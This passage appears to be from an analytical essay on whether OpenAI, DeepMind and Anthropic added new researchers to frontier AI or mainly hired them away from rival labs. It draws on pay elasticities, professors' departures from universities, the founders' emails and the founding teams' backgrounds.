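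Most of the newcomers weren't academics who had left for better pay. American universities had about 10,000 AI researchers in the 2010s, and a little under 3 per cent of them left each year. That makes about 3,000 moves over 11 years, less than a third of the increase in industry researchers. Others probably came straight from PhDs on stipends that don't appear in payroll records, or were company engineers who published for the first time.

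Pay can't be the whole explanation for the field's growth, because the number of AI researchers in universities more than tripled, from 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020, while their mean pay fell by 22 per cent after inflation. By the same arithmetic, we would have to conclude that the pay cut attracted them. Akcigit and colleagues think the average fell partly because a growing proportion of the field were students and adjunct teachers, who earn less than professors.

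A better estimate uses industry's share of AI researchers, which isn't affected by growth common to industry and universities. Based on the summed five-year counts, that share rose from 51.5 per cent in 2001–2009 to 63.6 per cent in 2010–2021. With a constant total, industry would have had nearly a quarter more people. Over the same period, industry pay rose relative to university pay by 40 per cent for men and 32 per cent for women. Dividing the increase in people by the increase in relative pay gives an elasticity of about 0.6 or 0.7. With *d* at 1, a lab that hires 100 people adds about 40.

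This estimate is still rough. It attributes some moves to pay that researchers made to use companies' computers or because they couldn't get a university post, which makes it too high. But it is probably too low for frontier labs in another respect, because it covers industry as a whole and the labs can also recruit from banks and carmakers. Those recruits add to frontier AI even though they were already in industry, so the supply of researchers to the labs should respond more to pay than the supply to industry in general. A value between 0.5 and 1 seems more believable for AI researchers than either 0.14 or 4.

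### What universities lost

Most of the people who left were young, but a professor's departure also affects the students she would have taught. Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors and checked when each first worked for a company. They found one departure in 2004, 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Altogether, 149 professors took jobs at companies and 62 started their own. The sample included 71 per cent of the AI faculty at the four universities Gofman and Jin checked, so the true number of departures may be closer to 300.

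The professors who left were increasingly prominent. Between 2005 and 2011, the professors leaving in a given year accounted for about 5 per cent of all citations to the AI faculty at the universities they left. By 2018 their share was almost 19 per cent. Of the 211 professors who left, 91 worked on deep learning, and about three quarters of those 91 had tenure. Some of the untenured professors may have left because their universities were going to let them go, so their departures are weak evidence of how attractive industry was.

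A third of these departing professors, 70 in all, kept a university position. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside universities rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021. Their records miss most consulting work, so the real figures are higher. The graduate OpenAI hired could have become a professor and still worked at Google one day a week. In that case, hiring her added less than one full-time researcher to frontier AI.

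Gofman and Jin counted the graduates of 84 universities who founded AI startups. When departures of tenured AI professors took an extra 2 per cent of a university's AI faculty each year for six years, the number of founders among its graduates fell by about 5 per cent. A typical increase in departures four to six years before a founder graduated was also associated with a 20 per cent fall in the startup's early funding, or about $1.66 million.

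The timing suggests that the students had learned less. Departures four to six years before graduation had the clearest effect, and most of these happened before the students arrived. If professors had taken their best students with them, recent departures should have mattered more. The effect was strongest when deep learning professors left, and among founders with a master's degree or a PhD. Startups in other areas of information technology showed no effect, so a general decline at the affected universities is an unlikely explanation.

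It is less clear that these universities trained fewer frontier researchers. A graduate who doesn't found a startup may join Google instead, which would increase the number of frontier researchers. Gofman and Jin looked at 424 PhD students who won prestigious fellowships in AI, and found no sign that fewer of them enrolled at a university after its professors left. So the departures probably made teaching worse, but they don't seem to have driven away the most promising students. The loss of future researchers may be smaller than in the invented example, where each departing professor would have trained one every two years.

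### How much of the talent did Google have?

Elon Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that Google and DeepMind together had about three quarters of the world's AI talent when he decided to co-found OpenAI. If he was right, almost anyone good enough for OpenAI either already worked for Google or would probably have ended up there, which would suggest that OpenAI mostly moved researchers between employers.

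A count from the period doesn't support him. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, emailed Musk a tally of papers submitted to ICLR by institution. Google had the most, with 83. Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had between 20 and 30 each, or 80 to 120 together. If Google had submitted three quarters of the papers, everyone else would have submitted only about 28. Even if DeepMind had submitted another 83, everyone else would have submitted only about 55, fewer than those four universities did. Later the same day, Karpathy put Google's share of all AI research at about a third.

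Papers are an imperfect measure because, as Karpathy told Musk, some companies care less about publishing. Musk may also have been thinking only of the very best people. Altman hoped to recruit many of the "top ~50" when he first suggested an AI project to Musk in 2015, and Google could have employed a much larger share of a group that small. Google was the largest recruiter of professors but did not dominate the market. Google and DeepMind hired 22 of the 149 professors who joined companies, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12, and others went to firms such as JP Morgan and American Express.

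Concentration matters because it affects whether Google can replace a researcher whom another lab hires. In 2018, universities still had many people who could publish at the main deep learning conference, even if few of them had trained a model on hundreds of processors. Google and OpenAI could both hire from that pool. If Google had employed three quarters of the people who could do the work, it would have struggled to find replacements outside frontier AI, and most of the hiring chains would have ended with an empty post. Reshuffling therefore describes what happened to the few dozen most sought-after researchers better than it describes what happened to the rest of the field.

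## Where did OpenAI's researchers come from, and what other offers did they have?

OpenAI first tried to recruit from the few dozen researchers whom every large lab wanted. The best evidence is the founders' emails, which became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk. The founders wrote them while deciding whom to hire and what to pay, so they are more reliable on these points than memories from years later. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the non-profit he had helped to fund. The case went to trial in 2026, and the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

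### The recruitment of 2015

In May 2015, Altman suggested that many of the "top ~50" might join an AI project. He imagined that a non-profit would own the technology and the researchers would earn what a start-up might pay. By late June he planned to start with seven to ten people and offer a competitive salary plus shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran. He also asked Musk to back the project publicly, even if Musk had no time for it, because that would help with recruiting.

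Altman almost didn't start OpenAI. He testified that Google had seemed so far ahead that starting a rival looked hopeless (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

In August, Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and a few others discussed the idea over dinner. Brockman had recently left the payments company Stripe, where he was chief technology officer. Altman recalls that Brockman agreed to join on the drive home. Brockman then recruited the founding team. He says the project still lacked a technical visionary, and Sutskever, who was at Google, took that role. Wojciech Zaremba, a PhD student at New York University, met the others at a gathering in Napa, California, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024).

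On 22 November Brockman sent Musk the offer letter he had been using, with a salary of $175,000. Musk approved it, but he wanted to promise $1 billion in funding in the launch announcement instead of $100 million, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. According to a draft of the announcement from 8 December, the pay was low compared with what others would offer.

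On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He said DeepMind was already cornering people at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had firmly agreed. About an hour before he expected the news to go out, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

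Altman was passing on a rumour, and the emails don't show whether DeepMind made the offers. Any it did make would have been meant to counter OpenAI, so they would be poor evidence of what the team would have done if OpenAI hadn't existed. Offers that people held before the launch are more useful.

### The founding team's alternatives

Brockman listed some of those earlier offers for Musk in February 2016, when asking how much to pay new recruits. The table covers the nine founding staff OpenAI named at its launch.

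| Founding member | Last post | Known outside offer | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Researcher at Google | $6 million a year at Google | Google Brain |
| John Schulman | PhD student at Berkeley | $250,000 a year at DeepMind | DeepMind |
| Wojciech Zaremba | PhD student at New York University | About $1.25 million a year at FAIR (verbal) | FAIR |
| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer of Stripe | None known | Probably a software start-up |
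| Andrej Karpathy | PhD student at Stanford | None known | Unknown |
| Durk Kingma | PhD student at Amsterdam | None known | Unknown |
| Pamela Vagata | Engineer at Facebook | None known | Unknown |
| Vicki Cheung | Engineer at start-ups | None known | Unknown |
| Trevor Blackwell | Y Combinator partner and robotics entrepreneur | None known | Unknown |

Three of the nine had an offer from a frontier lab. The best documented is Sutskever's, which he said was for $6 million. He gave that figure in testimony more than ten years later, when he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, but it is consistent with what he told the journalist Cade Metz in 2018, that he had turned down several times what OpenAI offered him. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) cites a tax filing showing that OpenAI paid him just over $1.9 million in 2016, a little under a third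 of $6 million. Musk's fight to recruit him helped end Musk's friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page, according to Fortune (2023).

Zaremba's offer is less certain, because FAIR never put it in a letter. Brockman presumably heard the figure from Zaremba, who had a reason to exaggerate it. Still, FAIR probably wanted him, since he had been an intern at Facebook and LeCun, who ran FAIR, was a professor at his university.

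DeepMind offered Schulman $250,000 a year in total, and he thought he could easily negotiate that up to $300,000. He instead accepted a $175,000 salary at OpenAI. By the day after the launch, OpenAI had raised his salary to $275,000, which was more than DeepMind had offered.

Brockman is the clearest addition to frontier AI among the nine. He had tried to write a chatbot before college and then given up on AI. He later wrote that for his first three years at OpenAI he wanted to become a machine learning expert but made little progress. In 2015, probably no frontier lab would have hired him as a researcher, though one might have wanted him as an engineer.

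The other five might or might not have worked at a frontier lab. Karpathy and Kingma had much the same background as Schulman and Zaremba, so at least one company probably wanted them. Karpathy's later move to Tesla suggests that he was willing to work for a company, though not necessarily a frontier lab. Cheung and Blackwell had spent their careers around start-ups and might well have joined another one. Depending on what these five would have done, between three and eight of the founding nine would otherwise have worked at a frontier lab.

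The researchers' choices also depended on one another. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, told Metz that a company hiring a star is also hiring everyone the star attracts. If Google had kept Sutskever, some of the others might not have joined OpenAI, and it might not have opened at all. Sutskever only changed employers, but his move may have brought people into frontier AI who would otherwise have stayed out.

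### What accepting lower pay shows

Zaremba's salary after the raise was about $975,000 a year less than FAIR's verbal offer. That is good evidence that he preferred OpenAI to FAIR for reasons other than salary, but it doesn't show whether his second choice was FAIR or somewhere else, such as a university.

A large financial sacrifice even weakens the case that he would otherwise have gone to FAIR, because someone who turns down $1.25 million for an uncertain non-profit might also have turned it down for a university. It is safer to infer that Sutskever would have stayed in industry, since he had already left academic research for Google and spent more than two years there. The same inference is fairly safe for Schulman, who had thought about how far he could push DeepMind's offer and so seems to have taken it seriously.

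The mission was probably one of the reasons. Altman told Musk that he thought everyone on the team was motivated by it, and on launch day he reported them saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. But he proposed the raise in the same exchange, so he wasn't relying on the mission alone.

The apparent sacrifice was also partly a bet on shares. The founding team received 0.25 per cent of Y Combinator's stock on top of their salaries. Brockman valued 0.12 per cent at $125,000. He had discounted it heavily because nobody could sell the stock for eight years, and he thought it might be worth about $750,000 by then. At his discounted valuation, the founders' share would be worth about $260,000.

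Researchers also turned down money for other reasons. Brockman told Musk that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, probably plus stock, and that he didn't think anyone good was accepting. Apple was secretive, so researchers who wanted to publish had reason to avoid it whatever they thought about the dangers of AI. OpenAI promised both openness and safety, so we can't tell from its low salaries which of the two attracted people.

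### The recruits of February 2016

Brockman's email also discussed two people outside the founding team. One was Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, who had invented generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Brockman considered him one of the two best scientists in the field who weren't at OpenAI. Google was paying him $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. The other was Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock that he would receive only if he stayed.

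OpenAI's standard offer by then was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, so Tulloch stood to lose about $500,000 a year. Brockman thought that Tulloch was very close to saying yes but that the pay cut worried him. Tulloch stayed at Facebook. Goodfellow had told Brockman that money wasn't his main concern, although he wanted to be able to buy a house in the San Francisco area.

Musk told Brockman to offer more and do whatever it took to get the best people. OpenAI seems to have followed this advice with Goodfellow. Metz found that it paid him more than $800,000 for 2016, even though he started only in March. That was more than a full year's pay at Google, although it included a one-time signing bonus. His move is therefore weaker evidence of the mission's appeal than the salaries in Brockman's email would suggest.

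Goodfellow left Google for OpenAI and returned after 11 months, so OpenAI moved him only temporarily between frontier labs. His return is better evidence than any offer of where he would otherwise have worked, because he took the job. His move could still have produced a net addition to frontier AI if Google hired an outsider to cover his work and kept that person after he came back.

The roboticist Pieter Abbeel is a better example of someone who came from a university. He joined in June 2016 while on leave from his professorship at Berkeley, and OpenAI paid him $425,000 for that year, including a signing bonus. Without OpenAI he would probably have spent the second half of 2016 at Berkeley. By the following year he and two other researchers had left OpenAI to start a robotics company.

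### The people missing from the emails

Emails about pay mostly concern people who are expensive to hire. Brockman had no reason to write to Musk about someone who accepted the standard offer, and other labs were also trying to hire the researchers they did discuss. Counting offers in the emails therefore makes moves between employers look more common than they were.

Recruiters also had a reason to stress rival offers. Brockman was asking whether he could pay more, and a list of what Google and Facebook were paying supported his case. He probably didn't invent the figures, but he chose which ones to include, and he had heard some of them from candidates who were negotiating with him.

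OpenAI employed 52 people during 2016 and spent a little over $7 million on their pay and benefits, according to Metz. Sutskever, Goodfellow and Abbeel received about $3.1 million of that. The other 49 shared roughly $4 million, an average of about $80,000 each. Many of them worked for only part of the year, so their annual salaries were higher, but few can have been earning nearly as much as those three.

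Some of OpenAI's less famous recruits could presumably have gone to Google too, even if their pay was modest and no OpenAI email mentioned another offer. People told the New York Times that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at large companies, and OpenAI's standard package was at the bottom of that range. Pay mattered to some recruits. Brockman thought OpenAI might have lost an undecided intern because it offered $9,000 a month, when Google's package was worth about $11,000.

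The early emails also cover a shrinking share of the staff. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI had 55 people and should have 200 by January 2020, because it was now limited by how many smart people were trying out ideas. Outside offers are on record for only a handful of the people it hired in those years.

### Recruits with unusual backgrounds

On launch day Musk advised the team to look for brilliant people who hadn't finished a PhD or even a bachelor's degree, and to hire them before they made a breakthrough. OpenAI did hire people with unusual backgrounds. They were not necessarily all net additions to frontier AI, even though neither a university nor a large lab was their obvious next employer.

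Some of OpenAI's researchers were already close to frontier work, though. OpenAI's *Team update* introduced Rafał Józefowicz as a former competitive programmer who had worked in finance and had been in deep learning for a year and a half. In that time he had helped build a leading language model at Google Brain. OpenAI hired him from a rival, although he would count as new to the field if judged only by his early career.

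Others had changed fields before OpenAI existed. According to OpenAI, Yura Burda finished a PhD in mathematics at 24 and switched to machine learning a year and a half before he joined. He joined in early 2016, so he must have switched in about 2014. Marcin Andrychowicz, who had won three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, also took up deep learning before OpenAI launched. Excitement about neural networks drew both of them into AI, and OpenAI then had to compete with other labs to hire them.

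Zain Shah is more likely to have been an addition to frontier AI. According to OpenAI, he had led deep learning work at Clara Labs, a start-up, and had recently built a search engine for animated images. Without OpenAI, he might have gone on building products at small companies. He was already in industry, so the Census figures on people leaving universities would not include his move.

### Alec Radford

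Radford is the best-known recruit without a doctorate. He started a company, Indico, with fellow students in a dormitory at Olin College, a small engineering college near Boston, and dropped out in August 2014, according to the Wikipedia article *Alec Radford*. In 2015 he and a colleague, Luke Metz, improved Goodfellow's image-generating method. OpenAI hired him in early 2016 and announced his arrival together with Goodfellow's. He later led the work on its first GPT language models.

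Radford had no academic career to give up, so his alternatives to OpenAI were to stay at Indico or join another frontier lab. Soumith Chintala, a researcher at LeCun's lab, FAIR, had mentored the image project and helped to get it published, according to The Boston Globe (2023). When Nvidia's chief executive presented the results in April 2016, the students watching from Indico's office were stung that FAIR got the credit. FAIR would have been well placed to offer Radford a job because it had helped with the work and was receiving the credit for it.

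Luke Metz had worked at the same start-up as Radford and was the other main author of the same paper. In 2016 he joined Google Brain through its new residency, a one-year programme that trained people in deep learning research and didn't require a doctorate. Radford could probably have done the same. Metz's case doesn't prove what Radford would have done, but it is hard to argue that no other lab would have taken him.

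Radford is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI added researchers to the field than his lack of a degree suggests. OpenAI may have brought him into frontier work a little sooner, or given him more freedom in it. These effects could matter a great deal for someone so productive, but they don't increase the number of researchers.

### Jared Kaplan and the physicists

Kaplan's alternative, a professorship at Johns Hopkins University, was further from frontier AI. He was a theoretical physicist, and by the end of 2018 he had written a paper with Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish, another theoretical physicist at OpenAI, on how many examples a neural network should process between adjustments. In 2020 he and McCandlish led OpenAI's work on scaling laws, which found that language models' errors fall predictably as developers use more data, more computing power and larger networks. Kaplan kept his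 university post during this work and later helped found Anthropic.

Kaplan had tenure in physics and would most likely have remained a professor if he hadn't worked with OpenAI. Few AI companies would have thought of making him an offer. The 2015 graduate, by contrast, would have gone on studying neural networks at a university and could have moved to Google at any time.

Kaplan might still have entered AI research without OpenAI. Google also hired theoretical physicists to study neural networks in those years, including Guy Gur-Ari and Ethan Dyer, and Kaplan was evidently ready for a new subject. But he started at OpenAI, and he seems much more likely than Radford to have been an addition to frontier AI. Because he kept his professorship, he at first added the equivalent of less than one full-time researcher.

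### Engineers

OpenAI may have added more people by hiring engineers than by hiring either dropouts or physicists. In about 2019, a quarter of its team mainly used software skills, according to Brockman. They did a large part of the research. Szymon Sidor, who worked on OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that most of the project was engineering. Scaling up existing methods was usually the fastest way to improve the results, so a good engineer was more valuable than someone who spent months on exotic models. In the same conversation, Altman complained that people kept telling him they needed a PhD in AI before they could apply.

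The supply of engineers is much more elastic than the supply of researchers, because there are far more good programmers than people who can lead research on neural networks. If OpenAI hires an engineer from Google Brain, Google can replace her with someone from its search or advertising teams, so frontier AI gains a person.

This example assumes that a quarter of OpenAI's hires were engineers, all of them net additions. For the other hires, it uses a supply elasticity of 0.7, near the middle of the plausible range for AI researchers, and a demand elasticity of 1. Out of 100 hires, the 25 engineers would add 25 people and the other 75 hires would add about 31, for a total of 56. If the same elasticities applied to all 100 hires, the total would be 41.

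The engineers, however, were individually easier to replace than anyone else on the staff. If one had turned down the job, OpenAI could have hired another with similar skills, but it had no obvious replacement for Kaplan, a physicist.

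## Did DeepMind and Anthropic draw on different pools of people?

DeepMind started when few companies were hiring neural network researchers and hardly anyone was paying for work on general AI. When OpenAI started five years later, Google and Facebook were already bidding for the people it wanted. Anthropic started five years after that, with people who had just left OpenAI. One would therefore expect many of DeepMind's first recruits, but almost none of Anthropic's founders, to be net additions to frontier AI.

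### DeepMind's first researchers

DeepMind grew out of university research. *Demis Hassabis*, a profile by the Cambridge research centre LCFI, says Hassabis designed and programmed a best-selling computer game at 17, later founded a games company, and then took a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London (UCL). He met Legg in a neuroscience unit at UCL. In *From academia to industry*, Legg (2014) describes leaving academia to start DeepMind and says the early team had backgrounds in systems neuroscience, deep learning, Bayesian statistics and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

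DeepMind's first well-known paper, from December 2013, described a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen image. Its lead author, Volodymyr Mnih, had done his PhD with Hinton in Toronto. Of his co-authors, Koray Kavukcuoglu had done a PhD with LeCun in New York, and David Silver had taught at UCL.

In 2010 such people had few frontier jobs open to them, since Google Brain didn't start until 2011 and FAIR until 2013. Microsoft, IBM and NEC had research labs that employed machine learning specialists, and Kavukcuoglu worked at NEC's American lab before he joined DeepMind. But those labs mostly aimed to improve products, and probably had little interest in hiring a neuroscientist who hoped to build general AI.

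Hassabis told a London audience in 2026 that he had known DeepMind would have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years" (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). He thought American companies were overlooking British talent. The American Bazaar quotes him calling the weaker competition for researchers in London a "huge structural advantage", which also helped DeepMind recruit from across Europe. He may be exaggerating his foresight in hindsight, but the opening dates of the rival labs support his main point.

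Weak competition also affects how many people DeepMind added to frontier AI. When there are almost no other frontier employers to recruit from, nearly all of a new lab's recruits come from outside the field, whatever the elasticities.

Some of those recruits would have left their universities anyway. If they had left at the rate Akcigit and colleagues found for young American AI academics in 2010, about 16 per cent would have gone to a company within four years. British academics may have left at a different rate, and DeepMind's recruits were probably more sought after than average. Still, a university was the most likely alternative for most of the researchers who joined before 2013. It was less likely for Hassabis, who had already run a company and could have started another.

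### When the large companies arrived

DeepMind's head start was closer to three years than five. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a start-up Hinton had founded in 2012 with his graduate students Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Akcigit and colleagues call the sale an early sign of companies' growing role in frontier AI research. Both students moved to Google, but Hinton split his time between the company and his university, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). The deal also supported the graduate students who stayed in his department.

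Hinton gave up little freedom by joining Google. He said that he and his students could work on whatever they liked and publish it whenever they liked, according to The Varsity's *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013). Google also gave him more computing power. Peter Norvig, one of its research directors, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that he had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

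Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind bid against Google for DNNresearch. Facebook opened FAIR later in 2013, and LeCun's colleague Rob Fergus took a job there too. By January 2014, Microsoft's head of research was comparing pay for deep learning experts with that of first-year NFL quarterbacks.

Google bought Hinton's company nine months before the Atari paper, so DeepMind can't have caused the purchase. Without DeepMind, large companies would still have been hiring deep learning researchers by 2013. Mnih, another of Hinton's students, finished his PhD that year, and he could very plausibly have followed the two who had just gone to Google.

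In January 2014 the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio told MIT Technology Review that the world had only about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still graduate students, and that DeepMind employed about a dozen. If his informal guess was right, DeepMind had nearly a quarter of these experts, but most of its staff of about 50 were not deep learning experts. The companies competing for such experts would have had less reason to recruit the rest of DeepMind's staff.

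Some of the experts also turned companies down. Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal, saying he didn't think earning ten times more would make him happier. He also planned to go from training four graduate students to 15 that year. He said companies had begun to send him grants because they realised they would soon run out of recruits.

Those 11 extra students would have nearly matched the number of experts at DeepMind, though they needed several years of training first. Demand could evidently increase the supply of researchers through grants as well as salaries. DeepMind was only partly responsible for this, since Google, Facebook and others were creating the same demand.

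### Adding a person or adding years of work

If a researcher would have joined Google in 2014 anyway, DeepMind added only a few years of their work to frontier AI, but it added the rest of their career if they would otherwise have remained a professor. A headcount from 2012 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

A useful unit is the researcher-year, which is one person working full time for a year. In an invented example, 12 researchers join DeepMind at the start of 2012 and stay until the end of 2019. Without DeepMind, four would have joined another frontier lab at the start of 2014, four would have done so at the start of 2017, and four would never have joined one.

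| What they would have done without DeepMind | Researchers | Years added by each | Researcher-years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined another frontier lab in 2014 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Joined another frontier lab in 2017 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Stayed in universities | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| All | 12 | 5 on average | 60 |

At the end of 2019, only four of the 12 would not be in frontier AI without DeepMind. But DeepMind has added 60 of the group's 96 researcher-years. So even if most of DeepMind's early researchers would be in frontier AI by now anyway, DeepMind could still have added most of the work they did in its first decade.

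The table leaves out backfilling. If Google hires four other academics in 2014 because the first four are at DeepMind, frontier AI still has four extra researchers after that year, but the extra researchers are now the four Google hired.

The objection that DeepMind only brought these careers forward is strongest for deep learning specialists such as Mnih. Large companies wanted almost anyone with his training by 2014, so a reasonable guess is that DeepMind added two or three years of his work. The neuroscientists had less to offer a company that wanted better image search, so DeepMind probably added more years of their work, and perhaps whole careers.

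In 2013, a dozen experts were a large part of deep learning, so bringing people into the field even two or three years early could matter a lot. A lab that does the same for a dozen people today adds a tiny fraction to the field.

### The Oxford groups and joint appointments

In October 2014 DeepMind recruited from two start-ups founded by Oxford academics. Dark Blue Labs worked on getting computers to understand ordinary language, and Vision Factory worked on recognising objects and text in images. Google hired seven people, three of whom remained professors at Oxford, according to The Next Web's *Google teams up with Oxford University to advance artificial intelligence research* (2014). The University of Oxford also named three doctoral students, bringing the total to ten.

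Phil Blunsom and Nando de Freitas, both professors, split their time between DeepMind and Oxford, while their co-founders Edward Grefenstette and Karl Moritz Hermann joined DeepMind full time. If all three professors among the ten recruits worked half time at DeepMind and the other seven worked full time, the group was equivalent to 8.5 full-time researchers.

DeepMind probably did not add most of this work. Google had owned DeepMind for nine months by then, and without it could have offered the same people jobs at Google Brain. They had also founded companies, so some of them were already leaving full-time university research. Other buyers were looking for such companies. Twitter bought Whetlab, a machine learning start-up whose founders included academics at Harvard and Sherbrooke, according to the University of Toronto's *Twitter buys Whetlab artificial intelligence and machine learning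 startup*.

DeepMind had the advantage of being close enough to Oxford that a professor could work at the company for part of the week and still see students, which would have been impossible from California. But Google had let Hinton work from its Toronto office, so it might have found a way to keep the Oxford professors near their university too.

Hassabis wanted DeepMind to combine the drive of a start-up with the brains of the greatest universities, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the two companies. Joint appointments with universities suited that plan and may have attracted professors who would have refused to leave academia entirely. Rivals also offered such appointments. For example, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had worked with Hinton, became Apple's director of AI research while keeping a post at Carnegie Mellon, according to the University of Toronto's *Six degrees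 of separation*.

Professors who split their time could also keep training students, some of whom might later join a frontier lab. The Oxford arrangement also included a seven-figure donation from Google and a programme of student internships. However, Blunsom stayed on leave from his job as a college tutor, so some teaching suffered.

### Anthropic's founders

DeepMind's founders had to persuade people that general AI was worth working on at all, whereas Anthropic's founders had been building some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists seven co-founders. The table below includes Mann as an eighth because the interview *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025) introduces him as a co-founder.

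| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Baidu, then Google Brain |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Stripe |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Google Brain |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Journalist at Bloomberg |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant on scaling laws | Physics professor at Johns Hopkins |
| Sam McCandlish | Researcher on scaling laws | Academic physicist |
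| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside | Google Brain |
| Benjamin Mann | Engineer on GPT-3 | Engineer at Google |

All eight had worked for OpenAI, although Kaplan was a consultant. Dario Amodei, Brown and Olah had also worked at Google Brain, so they had been willing to work for more than one frontier lab. Clark, Kaplan and McCandlish came from outside AI.

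If those three were net additions to frontier AI, however, OpenAI had already added them, so counting them for Anthropic too would count them twice. Crediting Anthropic with their work on GPT-3 and scaling laws, which some critics blame for speeding up AI, would also be double counting.

OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December and said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion of the news, lists others who left in the following weeks, including Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. Ten of the people it names went to Anthropic. Another, Jacob Jackson, left to build an image search engine.

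### Who replaced them

The ten moves from OpenAI to Anthropic could add people to frontier AI straight away only through backfilling.

The best-known arrival at OpenAI in those weeks was Jan Leike, who came from DeepMind to lead the alignment team, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He is a poor example of a net addition, because hiring him left a vacancy at another frontier lab. OpenAI might have needed him even if no one had left for Anthropic, because the team's previous leader, Paul Christiano, left at about the same time to do safety research outside the frontier labs.

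At the ordinary turnover rates used earlier, ten departures would eventually lead to about six new people entering frontier AI if half of the replacements came from outside it, and about two if only a tenth did.

Despite losing staff to Anthropic, OpenAI grew from about 100 people in early 2019 to 375 in February 2023. This shows that it could find new people, but not that it hired any of them because of Anthropic, since it had already planned to expand before the split.

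### Anthropic's later hiring

Anthropic's later hiring involved far more people than its founding did. It grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI grew from 375 to 770, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, grew from 150 to 275.

Together the three companies grew from 610 employees to 1,345, so at least 735 people must have come from outside them. Even if every new employee at Anthropic had come from OpenAI, OpenAI would have had to replace them all and hire nearly 400 more, so Anthropic did not grow simply by shrinking OpenAI. The 735 is not an estimate of the net addition of researchers to frontier AI, because some of these people surely came from Google or Meta and many were not researchers.

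Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The ten people who left OpenAI at the start would be about 0.2 per cent of that number, so their careers show very little about how many people Anthropic has added since, some of whom it hired from DeepMind.

### Did some people refuse to work anywhere else?

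A researcher who would work only for a lab she trusts to be careful is a net addition to frontier AI, even if Google has offered her a job. Anthropic may have attracted such people.

The founders' own accounts offer some support. Asked in July 2025 why the group had left OpenAI, Mann said they felt safety "wasn't the top priority there". His answer carries some weight because he was describing his own decision. But he was speaking more than four years later, as a co-founder of a company that recruits people partly on its reputation for safety. He was also explaining why he left OpenAI, not what he would have done if Anthropic had never existed, which might have been to go back to Google.

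Accounts from the time describe the split differently. OpenAI's announcement was about research and products. In May 2021 the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the split, who said it followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 (quoted in Matuschak, *Anthropic AI*). This may be the same disagreement in other words, since someone who thinks a company is neglecting safety may well blame its commercial deals.

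People's actions are better evidence than their later accounts. OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members when the Anthropic group left. None of them went straight to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI more than a year later, so most of the team was willing to keep working there. This count leaves out some important people, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety work at a more senior level, and Olah, who ran a separate team.

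Christiano's choice better supports the case for Anthropic. He and several others who cared about safety left OpenAI for small research groups that didn't train frontier models, and some of Anthropic's founders could have done the same. If three of the ten would have left frontier AI altogether without Anthropic, those three would be net additions. OpenAI would have had to replace them anyway, so only the other seven departures would count towards backfilling. The higher estimate would then rise from about six people to about seven, and the lower one from about two to between four and five.

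Anthropic may also have kept some later recruits in frontier AI when they were ready to give it up. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 (Zvi, *OpenAI*) and joined Anthropic within weeks. That August, a former colleague said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within months (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). But Leike had already worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, so he didn't object to frontier labs in general.

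Someone who had always refused to work at such labs would have no frontier job on her CV, so studies of moves between labs would miss her. The most convincing case would be someone who turned down Google or OpenAI over safety before 2021, worked on something else, and then joined Anthropic. If even 2 per cent of Anthropic's employees had done this, that would be about 100 people, ten times as many as left OpenAI to start the company.

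## What do moves between labs since 2022 show?

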